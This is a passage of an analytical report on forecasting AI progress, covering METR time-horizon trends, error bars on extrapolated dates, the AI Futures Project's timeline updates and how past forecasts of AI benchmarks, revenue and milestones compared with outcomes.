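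The agents could also look better than they would on a researcher's whole job because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an Anthropic analysis of 207,049 research sessions. It found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well and not on the problems they call hardest. If OpenAI's researchers do the same, the gap between benchmarks and research work as a whole is larger than Naam's ratios.

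Differences in how success is defined have the opposite effect. METR counts a task as passed if the final result passes its checks. OpenAI's headline rates count only successes without human intervention, even though a researcher may step in simply to change the request. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the 25% success rate for serving code as a 75% failure rate, although some of those tasks may have succeeded with help. In September, an earlier OpenAI post in the same series reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved human intervention. Counting assisted successes would therefore have more than doubled the success rate for those tasks.

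In that September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to label the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are uncertain and 37 of the other 80 are labeled successes. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two posts' figures may not match exactly.

Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, perhaps because the request is unclear or a file is missing. If a fifth of the tasks in OpenAI's October data were impossible regardless of length, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16, and Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 12. Naam discusses impossible tasks in an addendum, but the size of the correction depends on the share of tasks that are impossible, which can't be determined from the success rates alone.

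Whose working time is measured could matter even more. METR's times come mostly from professionals who are new to the task. OpenAI estimates how long a person would need, and if that person is a researcher who knows the code, the same task counts as shorter. In METR's original work on time horizons, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix a small set of issues in METR's own code. A difference of that size here would shrink the ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7.

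Finally, the benchmark side of the ratio is an extrapolation. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours. If the curve is as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's, the 50% horizon is about 66 hours, but METR's January suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The conversion also assumes that every doubling takes the same number of ECI points. If each doubling takes 7 points for recent models instead of Epoch AI's original 5, GPT-6 Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 equals 2.3 doublings instead of 3.2, and its converted horizon is about half as long.

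Even if the ratio of 33 is correct, it is a ratio of hours, not of capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale with equal steps for capability. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at METR's recent pace.

Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate how much delegated work agents can finish alone. The factor of 33 is much less certain, because one plausible correction could remove most of it. OpenAI could test that correction by asking outside professionals to do a random sample of its delegated tasks and comparing their times with its own estimates.

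## From a trend to a date

Whatever a time horizon is worth in practice, forecasters extend its trend into the future, and the arithmetic is short. If the horizon is now $H_0$ and doubles every $T$ months, it reaches a target $H^*$ after

$$T \times \log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}\ \text{months}$$

In May 2026, METR put the best model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month has about 167 hours, so going from 16 hours to a one-month horizon takes 3.4 doublings. That would take 12 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the middle of METR's recent estimates, and 24 months at the original doubling time of seven months. Thomas Kwa of METR says the original, slower trend implied a date of 2030. The faster rate moves that date to 2027.

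A date forecast from a trend can be wrong even if every past measurement is right. Progress may run above or below the trend, the analyst may have misjudged the slope, or the true curve may have a different shape from the fitted one.

### Noise and slope

Many analysts draw a straight line through the logarithms of past values and treat the scatter as temporary, so that a bad year has no effect on the next. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift instead, in which every setback or windfall is permanent:

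$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of the horizon in month $t$, counted in doublings, $\mu$ is the average monthly gain, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $\tau$ months the shocks add up to a variance of $\tau\sigma^2$. The forecaster also has to estimate $\mu$, by averaging the last $m$ monthly changes, and that average has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The forecast multiplies any error in $\mu$ by $\tau$, which multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. Together:

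$$\text{variance of the forecast error} = \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.3 doublings a month and the forecaster has 24 months of data.

| Months ahead | Noise term, $\tau$ | Slope term, $\tau^2/m$ | One standard deviation, in doublings | As a factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 36 | 36 | 54 | 2.8 | 7.2 |

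Noise matters more than slope error until the forecast extends as far into the future as the data extend into the past. After that, slope error matters more. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of 1.3 doublings is nearly five months, so a forecast of "in 12 months" means roughly "in 7 to 17 months", with a one-in-three chance that the actual date falls outside that range.

The same numbers give a 95% interval for the doubling time of about 2.5 to 6.3 months, which just excludes seven months. The gap between the 12-month and 24-month forecasts therefore comes mostly from the choice of which years to fit, which depends on whether the forecaster thinks the trend changed. Error in the estimated slope can't easily explain it.

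The value of 0.3 is an assumption and may be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. Extending their two fits of this relation to a technology that improves tenfold a year gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.4 or 0.7 doublings a month. One standard deviation at 12 months would then be a factor of 3 or 9. This extrapolates far beyond their data, since the fastest-improving technology they studied, DNA sequencing, fell in cost by 57% a year.

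### Testing the method on other technologies

Farmer and Lafond backtested cost forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and beer. They picked a past year, fitted a trend to the five most recent yearly changes in cost, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this gave them 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in this simple version. Good years tended to follow good years, so shocks cancelled out less than they would have if they were independent. Doubling the variance in the example above would raise the factor at 12 months from 2.4 to 3.5, and the factor at 36 months from 7.2 to 16. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records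 were long enough to test this well.

These results are encouraging for trend extrapolation, but Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster at the time would not have known which trends would last. The backtests show how well the method works on technologies that kept improving, and nobody can yet be sure that AI will be one of them.

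AI forecasters also have less data. Epoch AI found only 17 record-setting models in four years, so a two-year window holds eight or nine. With eight changes, the estimate of $\sigma$ is so rough that Farmer and Lafond's correction for it raises the expected squared error by 40%. The models aren't independent either. A few companies make nearly all of them, successive models often share data and methods, and testers run them on the same tasks, so one faulty group of tasks can distort the trend over a whole period. Farmer and Lafond could also pool 53 histories, while AI forecasters have only one, which analysts measure in several ways.

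On the older technologies, their forecasts kept improving as they lengthened the fitting window from 4 years to 16. Someone who thinks AI progress changed pace in 2024 has to discard most of the earlier data, which makes the slope error larger.

### The shape of the curve

The formula assumes that the average rate of progress is constant. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* relaxes that assumption with four growth models that fit METR's data about equally well: a straight line on the logarithmic scale (ordinary exponential growth), a quadratic and a power law (both faster than exponential when fitted), and an S-curve that levels off. The table gives the dates they imply.

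| Curve | Horizon reaches one month (95% credible interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Levels off | almost never | almost never |

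The dates from the exponential trend are too late if a month means 167 working hours, so Moss is probably counting all 730 hours of a calendar month.

Each interval covers the uncertainty within one curve but not the chance that the curve is wrong. To include that chance, an analyst can give each curve a weight and add the average variance within the curves to the variance between them. With equal weights on the exponential and the quadratic, the choice of curve accounts for about 58% of the variance in the one-month date and 73% in the 125-year date. The standard deviation of the 125-year date is 18 months, compared with 7 for the exponential alone. The equal weights are a judgement, since the data don't support one curve over the other. The S-curve can't be included in this calculation because it mostly gives no date, so its weight has to be reported as a probability that the event never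 happens.

Moss also tried a curve that rises to infinity at a specific date, but the data barely changed his starting assumption about that date. A METR researcher replied that the older records, going back to 2019, should favour exponential growth or something slightly faster. When Moss added those records, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although all of them fitted poorly around a visible kink in the data.

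The required success rate can change the forecast date as much as the choice of curve does. Using the exponential curve, Moss forecasts that AI will reach 80% success on randomly chosen one-month tasks in October 2030, two years after it reaches 50%. METR's staff disputed the low starting level used in this forecast. Moss estimated an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes for one recent model, while METR estimated 42 minutes.

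A small change in shape hardly matters for near targets and matters enormously for distant ones. Suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before. Then $k$ doublings take

$$3.6 \times \frac{1 - r^k}{1 - r}\ \text{months}$$

| Each doubling, compared with the last | 16 hours to 167 hours | 16 hours to 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 11 months | 28 months |
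| the same length | 12 months | 50 months |
| 10% longer | 14 months | 100 months |

In the first row, even infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months. Kwa notes that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no limit on the length of tasks it could complete, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point if such an AI is coming. But a 10% difference between one doubling and the next is much too small to detect in two years of noisy data.

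### The AI Futures model

The best-known forecasts that allow for such bending come from the AI Futures Project, whose *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates when AI will reach a series of milestones, allowing for AI's own contribution to AI research. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would take. Kwa warned that a single parameter, for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, could move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there was little data to set it.

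The group's dates have moved in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) then conceded that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as an anchor, because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other anchors, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times as fast software engineers work with AI. They extrapolate uplift by estimating how long the part above 1 takes to double. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, that part is 0.5.

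On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They wrote the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

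| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much faster AI makes them | mid-2028 |
| The full model, keeping only runs that match METR's assessment | February 2027 |

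Most of these rows depend on evidence from one company in one year, so the agreement between them means less than it seems to. METR's heavily redacted assessment was also the biggest single influence on the forecasters.

The last row needs particular care. The group took METR's assessment to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Before the assessment, even the group's most aggressive settings gave that speed-up a probability below 4% for November 2026. To get the February date, the group discarded every simulated run that didn't match it, which left only a small share of runs with the most extreme assumptions. If the model was wrong in a more basic way, there is no particular reason to expect those runs to describe 2027 well. The group looked for what had gone wrong and came to no strong conclusion. When it also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026,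 the dates moved later.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the starting value. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments, and a company has a strong incentive to give researchers more of this compute as they become more productive. Tadepalli calculates that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. He also cites a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep the latest AI. He converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times for researchers' own work, far below the 12 times in Anthropic's informal polls.

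The point about experiments is sound and weakens any forecast that credits AI with nearly all of the acceleration. The survey is weaker evidence because researchers compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, an earlier model that was already useful, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 had contributed. The answers also come from a different company.

Tadepalli also objects to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that can do all white-collar work. METR studied AI research, so its findings can't show how quickly skill there will carry over to fields where data are scarce and results are hard to check. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) shows how much depends on this, using a variant of the group's model in which AI gets better at two kinds of research judgement: finding small experiments that still work at full scale, and telling whether a measured gain has any real value. If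 both improve at the rate the group assumes, the model's date for AI that outperforms top experts at everything is June 2027. If the second, which is harder to train, improves at a sixth of that rate, the date is February 2029, though both rates are guesses.

### Is a simple extrapolation good enough?

Because so much depends on parameters that nobody has measured, extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart is a strong option. Anyone can repeat the calculation, see which points went into it, and notice when new ones miss the line. For near targets, the shape of the curve makes little difference, as the 11 to 14 months in the table above show.

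More elaborate methods have also gained little in other fields. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts from Wright's law, which links cost to the total amount produced so far. Wright's law did only slightly better, and when one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. If the comparison used actual production figures, as most backtests of this kind do, it gave Wright's law an advantage that AI forecasters lack, because they have to predict compute and staffing first.

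Extending the trend in a straight line may be wrong because the causes of the trend may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast growth since 2024 largely to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand very quickly while it used a small part of their compute. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as total compute, and the post's author expected doubling times to return to about seven months by the end of 2026 or in 2027. In the longer run, spending is also limited, since continuing to scale up after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

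Farmer and Lafond's work offers a partial answer, because their technologies also went through changes of method and investment, and the measured forecast errors include the effects. Such changes are more a reason for wide error bars than for abandoning the trend. METR's doubling time was still about four months in November 2026, so the predicted slowdown hadn't appeared by then. But few of the 53 technologies can have depended on an input that grew as fast as AI training compute, which has recently increased about fivefold a year. A forecast more than two or three years ahead therefore needs some account of where the compute will come from.

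Changes of task suite are easier to deal with, provided that METR runs enough of the same models on both suites. In the example at the start of this section, uncertainty about the starting point is the larger problem. "At least 16 hours" could mean 32 hours, which would shorten the wait by one doubling, or 3.6 months.

Feedback from AI research is the hardest objection to assess. Davidson describes a loop in which more capable models do more research labour, and the added research effort produces still more capable models. Its importance depends on whether it is strong enough to keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute. A straight line fitted to recent data includes the help that AI gives now, but not any increase in that help. In the AI Futures Project's figures, the line gives a date in mid-2027 and the full model gives February, so for a date this near, feedback seems to change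 the forecast by months. That difference overstates the effect of feedback, because the full model also starts from a higher level of research judgement.

Over longer periods the two approaches give different forecasts, and people who accept much the same evidence disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the AI Futures Project moved in the right direction but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His reason is that past observations are noisy and small differences in acceleration produce very different dates.

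Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves doesn't settle which curve to use. It ranked them mainly by their errors up to six months ahead, and over that range an exponential and a faster-than-exponential curve give much the same forecast. The curve that did best on three of its four measures has separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which nobody could have drawn in early 2024 because reasoning models didn't exist yet.

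### What several methods can add

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, compares the main forecasting methods: expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on computing power, and trend extrapolation. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed and checked their work. Forecasts from all four methods have moved towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

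Before combining such dates, an analyst has to check that they refer to the same event. One survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it visibly affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Metaculus needs questions that can be clearly resolved, so its targets are usually narrower and easier to reach, which makes the forecast dates earlier.

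Sarma and colleagues regard the movement towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. Their independence is doubtful, because survey respondents, traders and modellers see the same new products and read many of the same charts. An average of many forecasts with correlated errors can be nearly as uncertain as a single forecast. If six forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 9%, compared with 59% for independent errors.

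Comparing methods is more useful for finding out why they disagree. Surveys are slow and sensitive to wording, markets react quickly but handle distant questions badly, and compute models depend on assumptions, although these are explicit. If a compute model and a trend give different dates, an analyst can find the assumption responsible by changing one at a time until the dates match. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to do this kind of stress-testing routinely and to keep comparing influential models with events.

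They also advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely. Each scenario should come with observable signs that would prompt a change of plan. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Watching for such signs makes it less important to pick the right curve in advance, but it works only if someone can detect them in time. That would require tests with much longer tasks and data on research automation that companies hold.

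## How past forecasts of AI have turned out

Many forecasts about AI were for dates that have now passed, so they can be checked against what happened. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores and AI companies' revenue, and have mostly expected AI to transform work too soon.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% can't be simply right or wrong, because the event either happens or doesn't. Forecasters therefore often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

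- the event happens: $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$
- the event doesn't happen: $(0.7 - 0)^2 = 0.49$

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the score a forecaster can expect is

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The second term comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The first term is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

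A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, which found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Counting correct predictions is less useful because the count depends on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so forecasters have to be compared on the same questions.

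A single surprise is weak evidence that a forecaster is biased. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 50 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, and has a 69% chance of seeing at least one. Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but less so if they share a cause.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity. Its 169 participants included experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters, a term that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses mainly for people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes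 that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depend on how fast AI improves overall. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for the superforecasters' results, though a more plausible one for the experts'.

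Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors about AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat extending the trend.

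### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, recruiting most of them through X and its newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results.

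| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
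| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 ranked forecasters answered after that announcement, so most of them had to predict a rise of 17 points rather than 39.

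The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the forecasters' implied 3.4-fold growth to that figure would have given about $22 billion, closing 40% of the gap. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill, but the results suggest that this group found risk ratings harder to predict than test scores.

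### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, although she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. On 14 January 2026 she published new forecasts, including a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

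The record time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given somewhat under 20 hours, but Cotra forecast a higher figure because growth might have sped up. By 5 March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. She now guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that METR would be able to measure it.

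Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that in November the best models could complete tasks on METR's expanded suite that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the result is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. That forecast was too low, but it gave a one-in-five chance of a result at least that high, so on this evidence it was not badly calibrated. Her March guess so far looks too high. The comparison is rough, because 40 hours on the new suite may not equal 40 hours on the old one.

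Her range was still rather narrow. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, compared with 1.3 for a 12-month forecast in the random-walk example, which assumed moderate noise. Using 1.3 would have widened her range to between 11 and 51 hours.

Her January forecasts were also hard to reconcile with each other. She expected the best ECI score to rise from 154 to 169. At Epoch AI's original rate of 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that rise would multiply the horizon by eight, to about 39 hours, well above the 24 hours she forecast. The conversion is uncertain, and at 7 points per doubling the horizon would be about 21 hours. Even so, forecasters can check whether their predictions are consistent in this way before any results arrive.

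Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, expected slower progress than Cotra did. In an early-2026 copy of Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, they gave a 34% chance of a time horizon of more than 24 hours and a 14% chance of more than 40. On another Manifold question, *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, they at one point gave a 57% chance of 6 to 8 hours and a 13% chance of 8 to 16 hours, the range that Opus 4.6's time horizon fell in.

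Cotra had also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about 20%. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed all ten. AI had already beaten a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. She judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that she had partly chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to suit AI. She also scored her own forecasts, with help from two AI models, and several criteria were open to interpretation.

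### Forecasts that came too early

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. AI also helped software engineers less than the scenario had assumed. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

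The 65% grade comes from averaging categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but 7 of them were about computing power, which the group thought would then count too heavily. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central forecast, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph it had published, because the graph contained an error. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of AI 2027.

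Predictions about everyday work have been less accurate. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three from industry leaders that had not come true by January 2026. Elon Musk expected AI to become smarter than humans in 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AI to enter the workforce, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of all code. Some test-score forecasts have also been too high. *2025 in AI predictions* records one commentator's forecast of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%.

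In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* counted one success among five settled forecasts. The misses included an old prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be unusually bold.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and reached a different conclusion. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He wrote that events leaders expected within six months generally happened within six to 18 months. The two conclusions are compatible because the ledger counts a forecast as a miss whether the predicted event is six months or 30 years late. Todd's approach is more useful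 for deciding when to prepare for a change, while the ledger's matters more to someone who has to meet a fixed deadline.

### How the question changes the answer

The dates that experts give for advanced AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task was 2047, but the date for every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions asked what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap. At least one of the two dates must poorly reflect what the researchers believed.

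The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026, which used a much more specific milestone. The milestone requires a commercially available AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

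The median expert date for the milestone was 2050 and the median superforecaster date was 2047, but both assume that it arrives before 2100, and the median probability of that was 80%. An expert who held all the median views would therefore give only a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. The same expert would give a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 if the milestone arrives before 2100, which is a 60% chance overall. The overall chance would pass 50% in about 2057, so reporting 2050 without the condition makes the forecast about seven years too early.

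The panel's answers about time horizons are hard to reconcile. When the survey opened, METR's longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a little over one doubling in eight months. But their median date for reaching 8 hours was 2030, which allows at least three more years for another 1.2 doublings. Some experts may have expected progress to slow sharply or thought less carefully about the more distant question. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, almost matching the median forecast for the end of the year.

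Readers can misinterpret forecasts even when the question is clear. In an earlier survey, the panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Participants predicted what share of future panellists would choose each scenario as the best match for events, but the institute reported these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who was certain of moderate progress but expected a fifth of panellists to choose another scenario would answer 80%, not 100%. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

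### What short-range accuracy can tell us

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the near-term questions that had resolved had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Picking the most accurate participants therefore wouldn't have produced a noticeably different view of the long-term risks. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050, so we don't know whether accurate short-range forecasters will also prove accurate over long periods.

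Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project noted that the forecasters had been about right on benchmarks, which would naively suggest that human-level AI was on track for 2030. But the similar accuracy of those who expected it later weakens that inference, because people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

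More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but some may do little to show whether the superforecasters or the experts were more accurate. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be almost the same, at 0.0001 and 0.0081. If he has, that single result will strongly favour the experts.

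Changes in a forecast before its date arrives may also show how reliable it is. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found that, among the forecasters it tracked, nearly all who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, and all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. It notes that a consistent forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. Forecasters can move together without breaking that rule, because they may all be reacting to the same news. A long run of changes in one direction, such as the Metaculus median's 37-year move in six years, is more suspicious.

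### When the measure changes first

Some forecasts are too vague to score against what happened. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" more precisely before assessing it, and gave the more precise version about a 6% chance of coming true.

Even a precise forecasting question can be hard to score if the measure behind it changes or is incomplete. The AI Digest survey's fourth question about OpenAI's risk ratings was on persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, which increased the median forecast's error from about 6 percentage points to 13.

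Questions about the ECI have the same problem. Under its rules, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* resolves using the latest official scores, even if Epoch AI revises its method. If the meaning of the scores changes, the person resolving the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. Epoch AI switched to a new method in November 2026. Traders had been choosing between ranges 5 points wide, so even a small shift in the scale could change which traders win.

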